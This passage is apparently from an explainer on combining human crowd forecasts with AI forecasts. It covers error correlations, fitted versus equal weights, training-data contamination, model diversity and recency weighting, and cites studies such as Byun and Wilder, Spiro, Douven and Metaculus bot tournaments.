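For errors of 0.30 and 0.36 and a base rate of 50%, that is 0.108/0.25, or 0.43. The importer should therefore compare a measured correlation with 0.43 rather than zero. A correlation near 0.43 suggests that the AI system has its own evidence, and one near 0.83 suggests that it adds nothing.

The union vote example is exactly at the upper limit. The typical error is 0.447 for the crowd and 0.490 for the AI system, a ratio of 0.91, and the correlation between their errors is also 0.91. The formula therefore gives the AI system no weight, which is right because the crowd has all of the AI system's information and also knows the result of the vote.

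The importer can also test more directly whether the crowd and the AI system use separate evidence, by checking whether their forecasts rise and fall together among the questions that resolved Yes, and then among those that resolved No. If the evidence is separate, the forecasts should be unrelated within each group.

### When the AI system's quality is unknown

Calculating the best weight takes a record of resolved questions, which a new AI system doesn't have. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) worked out when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI forecast even without such a record.

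In their model, a person and an AI system each receive a noisy signal of some true quantity, such as the effect of an experiment. The person knows how good their own signal is. They can ask the AI system for as many forecasts as they like and see how these relate to their own, but they don't know how closely the AI forecasts follow the truth, because outcomes are expensive to observe. A combined rule counts as safe if it sometimes does better than the person alone and never does worse, for any AI quality the person considers possible.

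A person who knew the AI system's quality would gain from any information in its forecasts that they lacked. A person who doesn't know it is still guaranteed a gain if the AI forecasts have at least some minimum positive covariance δ with the truth and the two sources' errors are not positively correlated. "Errors" here means the noise that remains once the truth is fixed, so sources with separate evidence have uncorrelated errors and the shared-outcome effect doesn't arise.

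If the errors are positively correlated, a guarantee is still possible, but only if

γ < δ × (noise variance of the human forecast / total variance of the human forecast)

where γ is the largest covariance that the errors might have. For example, suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and half the variance of the human forecasts is noise. If the AI forecasts' covariance with the truth is at least 0.4, the errors' covariance must stay below 0.2. The guaranteed reduction in squared error is the square of the remaining margin divided by the variance of the AI forecasts. With a γ of 0.1 and an AI variance of 1, it is only 0.01, compared with a squared error of 0.5 for the person alone. With a γ of zero it would be 0.04.

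The ratio in brackets is smaller when the person is a better forecaster, which makes the condition harder to meet. In Byun and Wilder's simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, the combined rule beat the person only when the person's signal was noisier than the AI system's. They prove similar results for yes/no decisions like the importer's, using a rule that overrides the person only when this is justified even under the most pessimistic assumption about the AI system.

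This is a demanding standard. An importer who is content to gain on average and accepts some risk of doing worse can use an AI forecast in many cases where a gain is not guaranteed.

### Human and GPT-5 errors

Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation on real forecasts. In one data set, people and GPT-5-mini predicted the size of the effects in 43 social science survey experiments. Their errors had a correlation of 0.22. Combining the forecasts lowered the squared error to 0.00510, from 0.00524 for the recalibrated human forecasts alone.

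They also tried prompts meant to make the model's errors different, such as asking it to guess how people would be wrong and correct for that, or to avoid a line of reasoning it had already used. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and data set made the correlation negative. The prompt asked for an unreasonable forecast in the opposite direction from typical forecasters. On the survey experiments, the correlation fell to −0.34 and the combined error fell slightly, to 0.00490, even though the model's own error rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351.

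The other data set has 181 ForecastBench questions with expert human forecasts, whose errors had a correlation of 0.96 with GPT-5's. A correlation that high would leave GPT-5 almost nothing to add, but it may be unreliable, because the same table gives the human forecasts a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports 0.081 for superforecasters on the same benchmark.

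Byun and Wilder don't explain the 0.514, and other numbers in the table are odd too. GPT-5 scored 0.451 normally and 0.216 when told to be unreasonable, and a straight-line correction brought the human error down to 0.154. Scoring the forecasts against reversed or mismatched outcomes would produce this pattern, since a line with a negative slope can correct reversed forecasts. This is a guess that only the data could confirm.

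The cause matters because such a mistake would also inflate the correlation. In the example with errors of 0.30 and 0.36 and separate evidence, scoring the same forecasts against reversed outcomes raises the correlation from 0.43 to 0.91. The data behind the 0.96 need checking before anyone relies on that figure.

A correlation measured on one topic may not hold on another, either. Byun and Wilder fitted weights for the human and AI forecasts on all but one topic in the survey experiments, then tested them on the topic left out. For studies of how a message is framed, the error was 0.0123, compared with 0.0120 when the weights were fitted on that topic. For studies of attitudes to immigration, it was 0.0029 compared with 0.0005, about six times as large. An importer who has fitted weights on election forecasts should be careful about using them for strikes.

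### Do AI models make the same mistakes as each other and as people?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the pairs. The models may have known some answers from training, so Spiro repeated the test without the 27% of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. The mean correlation was then 0.78.

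Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one source with some noise. A standard measure of this is the effective number of independent forecasters, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) also cites it. With n = 3 and a correlation ρ of 0.77, it gives 1.18 forecasters. Spiro reports 1.3, which is the formula's limit as the number of such models grows.

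However, much of the 0.77 correlation may arise because the models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. At a base rate of 50%, calibrated forecasters with the same Brier scores as these models (0.161 to 0.183) would have an error correlation of about 0.70 even with entirely separate evidence. The models weren't calibrated, so the comparison is rough. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but that range probably comes from a different kind of question, since two calibrated people with Brier scores of 0.15 on yes/no questions would already have a correlation of about 0.6.

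The better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7, 12 and 14 points on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they all make in the same direction, but recalibration with a constant can.

Spiro also tested whether AI errors had spread to people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, the Community Prediction tended to move towards the forecasts that the models later gave, but both the crowd and the models also moved towards the actual outcomes. After controlling for this, Spiro found that the crowd had moved about 2% of the distance towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to 7%. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so it can't rule out a small influence. The later crowd forecasts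 also date from early 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots for research, so the test is weak evidence about crowds today.

A third test suggests that people and models had similar biases before anyone could have copied from a chatbot. Spiro calculated how much the crowd and the models overestimated the probability of events in each topic. On technology questions from before ChatGPT, both were about 25 points too high, and across five topics their biases had a correlation of 0.87. A plausible reason is that the models learned from what people had written. But the technology figure comes from only 16 questions, and the correlation for later questions was −0.28, a drop that could easily be due to chance. If the similarity is real, pooling a crowd with an AI system would not cancel those biases.

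In Spiro's data the crowd was also much more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model. By the formula above, that model should get no weight if the correlation between its errors and the crowd's was above 0.72. Current models are much more accurate, which raises this threshold.

### More accurate models agree more with people

AI forecasts may also become more like human ones as they improve. According to Peng and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber found that more accurate language-model forecasts tend to correlate more strongly with human aggregates. The paper calls this the accuracy-correlation effect.

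The finding concerns forecasts, but the weight depends on errors, so the finding does not show that better models are less useful to combine with a crowd. Two good forecasters agree more than two bad ones because both are closer to the truth. If the AI system in the example improved from an error of 0.36 to 0.30 with entirely separate evidence, the correlation between its forecasts and the crowd's would rise from 0.56 to 0.64, while the correlation between their errors would fall from 0.43 to 0.36.

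The same effect would appear if models became more accurate by learning from human forecasts or finding them online, in which case their errors would become more like people's. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites studies in which different language models made correlated errors, with stronger correlations among more capable models. Those studies compare models only with each other, so they don't settle how model errors relate to human errors. The importer would have to measure that relationship for its own two sources.

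### Counting the same evidence twice

Sometimes the AI system's forecast already incorporates the crowd's. Suppose the AI system's own research points to a 40% chance of a strike, but it then finds the crowd's 80% online and moves halfway, to 60%. The importer averages 80% and 60% and gets 70%, believing that each source has half the weight, but the crowd has three quarters and the AI system's research has one quarter. An equal average of the crowd and the research would be 60%. The importer would wait at 60%, whereas at 70% the decision is a toss-up.

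If the AI system copies the crowd, extremizing makes the problem worse, because a factor of √3 turns two 80% forecasts into a combined forecast of 92% with no new evidence.

Double counting also happens in the other direction, when members of the crowd ask chatbots. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) describes the risk that an AI assistant anchors many people on the same number, which makes their forecasts less independent and could make the group's median less accurate. This can happen even if each person's own forecast improves. Xu and colleagues cite a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts, even when the assistant was instructed to be overconfident. Combining the crowd's forecast with the AI system's may still help less than before, because the crowd's forecast already includes the AI system's opinion. Weights fitted on questions from before people used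 chatbots would then give the AI system too much weight.

Bots cause a similar problem. If fifty bots are built on only three language models, their median looks like the opinion of a crowd but may contain little more information than one good AI forecast. An importer who gives every bot and every person one vote would let the bots outweigh the people. It is better to combine the bots' forecasts into a single AI forecast first, then pool that with the human forecast.

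### Keeping the forecasts separate

The simplest remedy is to hide the crowd's forecast from the AI system. The importer can leave it out of the prompt and block prediction markets and forecasting platforms from the system's searches. News articles also quote market prices, so a second model can check the search results and written reasoning for these prices, and the importer can discard any run that used one. Hiding the crowd's forecast may make the AI forecast less accurate on its own, but the importer can still combine the two. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), models improved after seeing the human median, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

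If the AI system has already seen the crowd's forecast, the importer can use only the part of the AI forecast that the crowd's doesn't predict. Byun and Wilder use this method in their proofs, and it has three steps:

1. Fit a line that predicts the AI system's forecast from the crowd's, using past questions.
2. Subtract the predicted AI forecast from the actual one. The difference is called the residual.
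3. Add a fraction b of the residual to the crowd's forecast.

Suppose the AI system forecasts 68% on average when the crowd forecasts 80%. Its forecast of 60% is then 8 points lower than expected, so with a b of 0.5 the combined forecast is 76%. If the AI system had forecast 72%, the combined forecast would be 82%, because 72% is 4 points higher than expected, even though it is below the crowd's 80%. If the AI system always copied the crowd, the residual would always be zero and the importer would keep the crowd's forecast.

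The importer can fit the line in the first step on hundreds of questions that are still open, because fitting it doesn't require outcomes. Only b has to be estimated from resolved questions. If there are none, a small b is safer than an even split. The crowd's forecasts should be calibrated first, since the method starts from them.

The method also extremizes when it should, as in the earlier example, where two calibrated sources with separate evidence each forecast 70% from a base rate of 50%. When the crowd forecasts 70%, such an AI system forecasts 53% on average, so its 70% is 17 points higher than expected. With the best value of b, 0.86, the combined forecast is again 84.5%.

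The cleanest option is to collect the forecasts independently. An importer that runs its own panel can ask each member for a probability before they see the AI system's forecast or each other's, and again afterwards. The first answers are the ones to pool with the AI forecast. The revised answers are useful on their own, but they already take the AI forecast into account, so pooling them with it would count it twice. It also helps to record the main evidence behind each forecast, as Xu and colleagues recommend for systems made of several AI agents, because comparing the sources can reveal overlap that the percentages don't show.

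The importer can't control what members of a public crowd have read. It can look up the crowd's forecast from before the AI system's forecast became public, but that older forecast misses recent news. Using it also won't help if members consulted the same chatbots on their own.

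## Equal weights, fitted weights and picking the best few

The importer can weight the crowd and the AI system equally, fit the weights to past questions, or drop the weaker source. In the previous section's main example, with an error correlation of 0.65, the best weight on the AI system is 25%, which gives the pool a Brier score of 0.085. Equal weights and the crowd alone both score 0.090. But the importer has to estimate the best weight from resolved questions, and a bad estimate can worsen the score by more than the 0.005 that the best weight would improve it.

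### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often found that a plain average of several forecasts beats a combination with fitted weights. This is surprising because fitting could have produced equal weights. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing ways of combining forecasts of economic growth in seven countries. The usual explanation is estimation error, meaning that the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in past data that don't recur.

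For two sources the cost is easy to estimate. Suppose the importer chooses the weight that gives the best Brier score on n past questions. The standard error of that weight is roughly

typical error of the pool / (√n × typical difference between the two forecasts)

In the example, the pool's typical error is 0.29 and the two forecasts typically differ by 28 points. With 25 resolved questions, the standard error of the fitted weight is then 21 points, so the weight will often be as low as 4% or as high as 46%. On the strike question, a weight of 4% gives a pooled forecast of 79%, and a weight of 46% gives 71%. On new questions, the error in the weight worsens the Brier score by about the pool's score divided by the number of resolved questions used to fit the weight.

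| Resolved questions | Standard error of the fitted weight | Average increase in the Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 21 points | 0.0034 |
| 100 | 10 points | 0.0009 |
| 400 | 5 points | 0.0002 |

Equal weights add 0.0050 in this example, so fitting does better on average after about 17 questions. Fitting needs more questions when the sources are closer in quality. If the AI system's typical error were 0.32 instead of 0.36, the best weight would be 41%, equal weights would add only 0.0006, and the importer would need about 140 resolved questions before fitting did better on average.

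The number of weights matters as much as the number of questions, because each extra weight adds about the same amount of estimation error. Someone who fits 15 weights on 160 questions can expect this error to worsen the pool's Brier score by around a tenth.

Even a long record may leave the weight uncertain. Alur and colleagues fitted weights for their AI system and the market price on 1,610 prediction-market questions, and the 95% interval for the AI system's weight ran from 12% to 47%. The two forecasts were probably close on most questions, so there was little evidence about which to trust, and a wrong weight within that range would reduce accuracy only slightly.

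The importer can also compromise between a fitted weight and 50%. If it expects the best weight to be within about 15 points of 50% in most cases of this kind, a standard formula gives the fitted weight a share of 15²/(15² + standard error²) and gives the rest to 50%. With 25 questions, the share is about a third, and a fitted weight of 25% becomes 41%. With 100 questions, the same fitted weight becomes 33%.

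### How many questions it takes to tell two rules apart

Noise also affects comparisons between pooling rules. Suppose two rules typically give forecasts 5 points apart and one of them is exactly right. Its average advantage on the Brier score is only 0.05², or 0.0025, but its advantage on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.03 if the typical error is 0.30. It therefore takes almost 600 questions for the average advantage to reach two standard errors.

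Telling two rules apart takes about 36 questions if their forecasts differ by 20 points and more than 14,000 if they differ by 1 point. The linear and log pools of the crowd's 80% and the AI system's 60% are about 1 point apart, so no realistic record could show which pool is better for pairs of forecasts like this one.

### What fitted weights did for AI models

The tests below pool AI forecasts without any human ones, so they are only indirect evidence about the importer's case. A human crowd may differ from an AI system more than AI models differ from each other, and the gap in accuracy may also be larger.

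Peng and colleagues used forecasts by 70 models on ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups of these models, each with more than 1,000 yes/no questions that every model in the group had answered, and split the questions into a training half and a test half. In each group they found the model that did best on the test half, then checked whether any two weaker models together could match it. This gave 1,121 pairs.

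| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched or beat the strongest model | Share of all pairs that did | Share of pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Log-odds pool, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Log pool, equal weights | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |
| Harmonic mean | 8 of 16 | 4% | 59% |
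| Precision rule | 10 of 16 | 4% | 59% |

The precision rule needs no past data and gives more weight to whichever forecast is closer to 0% or 100%. Three other fixed rules succeeded in 5, 6 and 9 groups.

Counting groups makes every rule look better than it is, because a group has about 70 pairs on average and needs only one to succeed on the test half. By this count the precision rule looks almost as good as the fitted linear pool, although only 4% of its pairs succeeded. The figure of 11 of 16 means that most groups contained a good pair, but nobody could have known beforehand which one it was. The share of pairs that succeeded is a better guide for someone who has to choose in advance.

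On the same pairs, the fitted linear pool had a better Brier score than the equal-weight one 85% of the time, and the fitted log-odds pool beat its equal-weight version 77% of the time. This is consistent with the puzzle because Peng and colleagues estimated only two weights on at least 500 questions. They also split the questions at random instead of by date, so the training half resembled the test half more closely than the importer's past questions will resemble its future ones.

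Much of the gain from fitting probably came from correcting the forecasts. The weights didn't have to add up to 1, and in nine of the 16 groups those of the best linear pair added up to between 0.66 and 0.80, which lowers every forecast. In one of these groups, the best linear pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with 0.23, so if both forecast 60%, the combined forecast was 41%. This pair scored 0.152, compared with 0.180 for the strongest single model and 0.173 for the best log-odds pair. Some ForecastBench questions are about combinations of events, such as rain in one city but not in another. Most such combinations don't happen, which may be why lower forecasts did better.

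The other seven groups all include Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, so they cover newer models and more recent questions. In these groups, the weights of the best linear pair corrected almost nothing, summing to between 0.99 and 1.06. The five groups that Peng and colleagues highlight for the clearest gains are all among the older nine. In six of the seven newer groups, the best log-odds pair roughly tied with the strongest model, scoring within 0.002 of it, with 95% intervals of about ±0.01.

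Peng and colleagues tested whether correction alone explains the gains by applying Platt scaling to each weaker model separately. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 groups but matched the best pair in only 2, so averaging seems to add something beyond correction. However, the pairs had many more chances than the single models to score well by luck, and they did not correct the strongest model.

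Adding more models hardly helped. The fitted linear pool succeeded in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) tested a case where fitting weights is harder, with many sources and few questions. Fifteen models, from the small Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, gave probabilities without news search for questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Douven fitted a small neural network and a logistic regression with a weight for each model on 160 older questions. The test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended.

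| Rule | Brier score on the 94 questions |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds mean and the harmonic mean did worse than the median. The differences between the fitted rules and the plain averages are large, and some are statistically significant. The neural network, for example, beat the mean on 62 of the 94 questions. But the mean was so overconfident that always saying 50% would have beaten it easily, and the regression did only slightly better than a constant 50%.

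The fitted rules may therefore have gained mostly by moving forecasts towards 50%. The regression's Brier score was 23% better than the mean's, yet it scored better on only 46 of the 94 questions. Hedging would produce this pattern, because a hedged forecast scores slightly worse than the mean when the mean is confidently right and much better when the mean is confidently wrong. Douven also found a formula that subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the result as log-odds. Its forecasts always fall between 27% and 73%, and its Brier score of 0.243 was almost as good as that of the regression with all fifteen models.

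Both studies suggest that an importer should correct the AI system's forecasts before comparing weights. Otherwise a rule can seem to combine the sources better when it is only offsetting one source's bias.

### Track records that include the answers

Fitting weights requires a fair record of past forecasts, and a language model's record is unfair if its training data contain the answers, a problem Douven calls contamination. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and 44% of those that resolved later. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%.

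Contamination also changes which models look best. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the fifteen models on Douven's original 208 questions but ninth on the 94 clean ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, rose from 14th to sixth. The average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than the average of the ten larger commercial models on the original questions, but only 9% worse on the clean ones. Some of the reshuffling is chance because, as Douven notes, 94 questions are too few to rank fifteen models reliably.

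An importer that kept the models with the best scores on old questions would partly be selecting those with the most recent training data. It should fit weights and choose models using only forecasts made before anyone knew the outcome, which usually means keeping its own record of live forecasts.

Douven's comparison with the Manifold market also shows a case where equal weights are a mistake. On the 208 questions, the average of the fifteen models had a Brier score of 0.266, and the market's closing price scored 0.098. The closing price reflects news up to the last moment, so Douven also looked up the price at the date when each model's training data ended. Each model's score was still 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. The models' average scored about twice as badly as the August 2025 price, which scored 0.132. Some markets had no trades by then, but leaving them out barely changed the ratio.

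With scores that far apart, an equal-weight linear pool beats the market only if the two forecasts typically differ by more than 52 points. Fitting the weights would give the models no weight unless the correlation between their errors and the market's was below 0.70. Equal weights are a reasonable default when sources are about equally good, which these clearly weren't. Douven's models had no access to news, and the bots in recent tournaments are much closer to human forecasters.

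### Accurate sources or different ones

The previous section's formula can favor a less accurate source whose mistakes differ from the others'. Aitchison, Jeen and two colleagues at Mantic Technologies, a London company that builds forecasting systems, looked for this effect among five models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026). Four were standard commercial or open models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5), and the fifth was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions.

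Each model answered 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus bot tournament three times, using the same research material. The researchers then tried all 101 ways of building a team of five forecasts with at most three from any one model, averaged the probabilities within each team and compared the teams' Baseline scores. The highest-scoring team had two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

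Each model's importance was measured by removing it and finding the best combination of the rest. Removing Grok 4 worsened the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing the specially trained model worsened it by 0.6 points. Removing either Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 worsened it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Grok 4's forecasts differed more from those of the other commercial models.

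The result fits the theory, but the evidence is thin. A difference of 1.7 points is about what a forecaster gains by saying 81% instead of 80% about an event that happens. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it. They regard the order of the models' contributions as reliable and the sizes as rough, but even the order could change with another set of questions. Their measure of diversity compares forecasts only with each other, so it can't separate useful disagreement from error.

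Douven's regression seems to support the same idea. The models with the most distinctive errors tended to get the largest weights, positive or negative (a correlation of 0.48), while a model's own accuracy had almost no relationship with its weight. Nine of the fifteen weights were negative. But fitting fifteen weights to similar forecasts on 160 questions can also produce large positive and negative weights by chance, so the weights are a poor guide to which models would help on new questions.

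Metaculus surveyed the makers of the bots in its spring 2026 tournament and compared their answers with the bots' scores. Among 41 bots, those that combined more than one model did slightly worse than the rest (a correlation of −0.10), and so did those that averaged several forecasts (−0.19). Bots that extremized their forecasts also did worse (−0.30). None of these correlations is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Makers who combined models differ from those who didn't in many other ways, so the survey doesn't establish whether combining models helps, though any benefit was too small to stand out.

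### Ten runs of one system

Averaging several runs of the same system raises fewer problems because the runs are equally good, so there is no reason to weight them differently. Alur and colleagues compared three ways of averaging their system's ten runs on the 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest run | 0.1142 |

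The three averages differ by at most 0.0004, far too little to rank them on 498 questions. Averaging improves on a single run by about ten times that much. On the set of 1,610 market questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs, and the next ten added a little more.

Alur and colleagues also tried replacing the average with a supervisor, another language model that reads the ten runs' reasoning. When the supervisor had to pick the best run, the score was 0.1191, barely better than with no combination, and in 7% of cases its choice was at least as bad as the three worst runs. When it could weigh the arguments and choose its own number, the score was 0.1168, still worse than the plain mean. They found that the supervisor gave too much weight to unusual opinions.

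Only a supervisor that searched for new information did better than the mean, with a score of 0.1125. It identifies disagreements between the runs, such as over the base rate of an event, and does its own searches to resolve them. Then it gives a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean.

The supervisor's advantage of 0.0015 may be noise, because Alur and colleagues' two comparisons differed by more than that in their scores for a single run (0.1182 and 0.1199). The method is still sensible, because a search can add evidence that none of the runs had. The importer can also look for new evidence about the strike. If the crowd is at 80% and the AI system at 60% because only the crowd expects the union to reject the latest offer, calling someone at the port may improve the forecast more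 than any choice of weights.

### Keeping the best few

When sources vary widely in quality and there are many of them, the most important decision is which ones to drop. Metaculus tests this in its bot tournaments by building teams of different sizes from the top of the ranking. For yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus ranks the bots on one set of questions and scores the teams on another, which the Pros have also answered. This prevents bots' luck on the selection questions from raising their team's score, as it could have for the best pairs and teams in the other studies.

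The score is the bot team's Peer score with the Pro team as the only opponent, so a negative score means the Pros did better. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. The team of four scored best, but the differences were too small to call any of these sizes better than another. Scores fell as teams grew from ten to about 50 bots, then levelled off.

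The same thing happened in the summer. Wilson reports a score of −0.26 for the top ten bots and −12.08 for all 274 together, and teams of 30 or more also did worse than the top ten. A score of −12.08 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, the team of all the bots typically gave it about 71%. The 95% interval for the ten-bot team in spring was about 3.6 points either way. The gap between the top ten and all 274 is more than three times that, while the differences among teams of two to ten are well within it.

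Taking the median doesn't protect a team against a majority of mediocre forecasts. More than 60 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament were Metaculus' own test bots, nearly all of which used the same short prompt with different models, including some older and weaker ones. Each of their forecasts counted as much as one from the best competitors.

Picking the best few also takes less data than fitting weights. In the spring ranking, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and each average had a confidence interval about 8.5 points wide. The record separated these ten from most of the field but was too short to show which of them was best, so it gave no good reason to weight them unequally. An importer with access to several AI systems can use its resolved questions to drop the clearly weaker systems, then take the median of the rest.

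## Old forecasts, new forecasts and changing models

Crowd and AI forecasts often date from different times, but the pooling rules so far treat the crowd's 80% and the AI system's 60% as if they were made at the same time. In Bright Line Watch's comparison, the Metaculus probabilities are a snapshot from August 11, 2026, while the AI forecasts come from July. The importer's record of past results can also be out of date. A long record gives more precise weights, but the AI system behind its oldest results may have little in common with the one the importer uses today.

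### What a stale forecast costs

If a source is calibrated and keeps up with the news, its old forecast gives no hint of which way it will move next. The cost of using the old forecast instead of the new one is then easy to calculate:

average Brier score of the old forecast = average Brier score of the new one + average squared change

If forecasts typically move 10 points in a week, a week-old forecast scores 0.01 worse. That is twice the improvement from using the best weight in the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.65. Because the formula squares the change, a 30-point move on one question worsens the total score as much as 10-point moves on nine questions.

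The importer can sometimes use a newer forecast to update an older one. Suppose the crowd's 80% dates from Monday, and the AI system's forecast fell from 70% on Monday to 60% on Friday because talks resumed. The AI system's odds fell from 2.33 to 1.5, which multiplies them by 0.64. Multiplying the crowd's odds of 4 by the same factor gives 2.57, or 72%. The average of 72% and 60% is 66%, so the importer would wait, whereas the average without the update is 70%. The method needs an average of many AI runs on both days, because the difference between two single runs may be mostly noise. It also assumes that the crowd hadn't already expected the talks to resume.

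### The Metaculus formula

Metaculus calculates its Community Prediction in three steps:

1. Keep only each person's latest forecast, and number these from 1 for the oldest to N for the newest.
2. Give the forecast with number n a weight proportional to e^√n.
3. Take the weighted median. To do this, sort the forecasts by probability and add up their weights from the lowest until the total reaches half.

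With 100 forecasters, the weights work out as follows.

| Forecasts | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Newest 1 | 5% |
| Newest 10 | 43% |
| Newest 13 | 53% |
| Newest 20 | 69% |
| Oldest 50 | 4% |

According to Metaculus, about √N of a question's N forecasters have to update before the Community Prediction changes substantially, which is 10 out of 100 or 30 out of 900. Changing a larger crowd's prediction therefore takes more updates, but from a smaller share of its forecasters.

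The formula uses the order of the forecasts and ignores the time between them. If all 100 people forecast in January and nobody returned, the Community Prediction in June would still reflect only their January forecasts. To address this, Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the person updates or reaffirms it. A forecast would lapse after three days on a 30-day question about the strike and after six months on a five-year question. Users can change this percentage in their settings.

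### Freshness and crowd size

Giving more weight to new forecasts means relying on fewer people, which makes the result noisier. How much this matters depends on whether there has been news. Suppose 100 people forecast with a typical individual error of 18 points, and news moves the right probability by 10 points. Only the newest 20 forecasts reflect the news. The table shows the expected squared error of four weighted averages, measured against the right probability.

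| Rule | No news | News that only the newest 20 reflect |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 equally | 0.0003 | 0.0067 |
| Metaculus weights | 0.0010 | 0.0019 |
| Newest 20 only | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Newest 5 only | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |

The Metaculus weights lose little accuracy when there has been no news, because the weighted average is still about as precise as an equal average of 34 people's forecasts. When there has been news, they remove most of the error that outdated forecasts cause. Keeping only the newest 20 forecasts beats weighting everyone equally if the chance of such news is above about 20%. Keeping only the newest five barely beats equal weighting even when there has been news.

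The 18 points are realistic. Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, found that forecasts on the same Metaculus question had an average standard deviation of 18.1 points, although some of that spread comes from forecasts made at different times. They tested several recency rules on 650 questions with an average of 893 forecasts each. They scored each rule early, midway and late in a question's life and averaged the results. All the rules in the table take a median.

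| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All forecasts equally | 0.143 |
| Newest 20% only | 0.143 |
| Exponential decay | 0.151 |
| Weights based on detected changes in opinion | 0.137 |

Exponential decay did worse than ignoring age because it discounted older forecasts too steeply. Each forecast counted 10% less than the next newer one, so the newest seven got half the weight. With 900 forecasters, the Metaculus formula gives half the weight to the newest 40.

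Hassoun and colleagues' own rule estimates when opinion last changed. It sorts the forecasts into five ranges of 20 points each and calculates, for every possible moment, how likely it is that the forecasts before and after came from different distributions. A forecast's weight is the probability that the last change happened before it. On a 2017 question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, a burst of forecasts in early August looked like a change in opinion. Later forecasts got weights between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones got less than 0.25. If opinion hasn't changed, the weights stay close to exponential decay.

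The improvement from 0.143 to 0.137 is modest, and the rule's gain over simpler rules varies by question. The rule doesn't distinguish justified changes of opinion from unjustified ones, and on some questions it moved with the crowd in the wrong direction.

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more in Sevilla's test on 899 Metaculus questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* reports that the Metaculus weights improved the Brier score of the median from 0.134 to 0.121, and that of the log pool from 0.130 to 0.116. The log pool's gain was almost three times the further gain from then moving the pool away from 50%. The two tests may disagree partly because of timing, since old forecasts do less harm soon after a question opens, when no forecast is very old.

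The Good Judgment Project also gave more weight to recent forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes how the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls that asked for probabilities. Over 261 events, market prices beat the simple average of the polls. But polls of people working in teams beat the markets once the researchers gave old forecasts less weight, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result. The researchers made all three adjustments together, so the comparison doesn't show how much giving old forecasts less weight contributed.

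A smaller crowd can be more accurate than a larger one. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) used later data from the same project and found that small groups of top forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size, in both markets and polls. Leaving out people whose forecasts are old loses little accuracy if the people who keep updating are the better forecasters.

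*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) applies the weights to 694,442 forecasts on 303 of the project's questions. A person's weight depends on their past accuracy and on how often they update their forecast on a question.

### Bots that refresh every hour

Frequent updates are a sign of attention in people, but a bot can produce a new forecast every hour without finding anything new. Suppose the importer runs its own pool with the Metaculus formula, and 80 people all forecast 80% while 20 bots all forecast 60%. The bots refresh hourly, so their forecasts are always the newest. They are a fifth of the pool but have 69% of the weight, so the weighted median is 60%, compared with an unweighted median of 80%.

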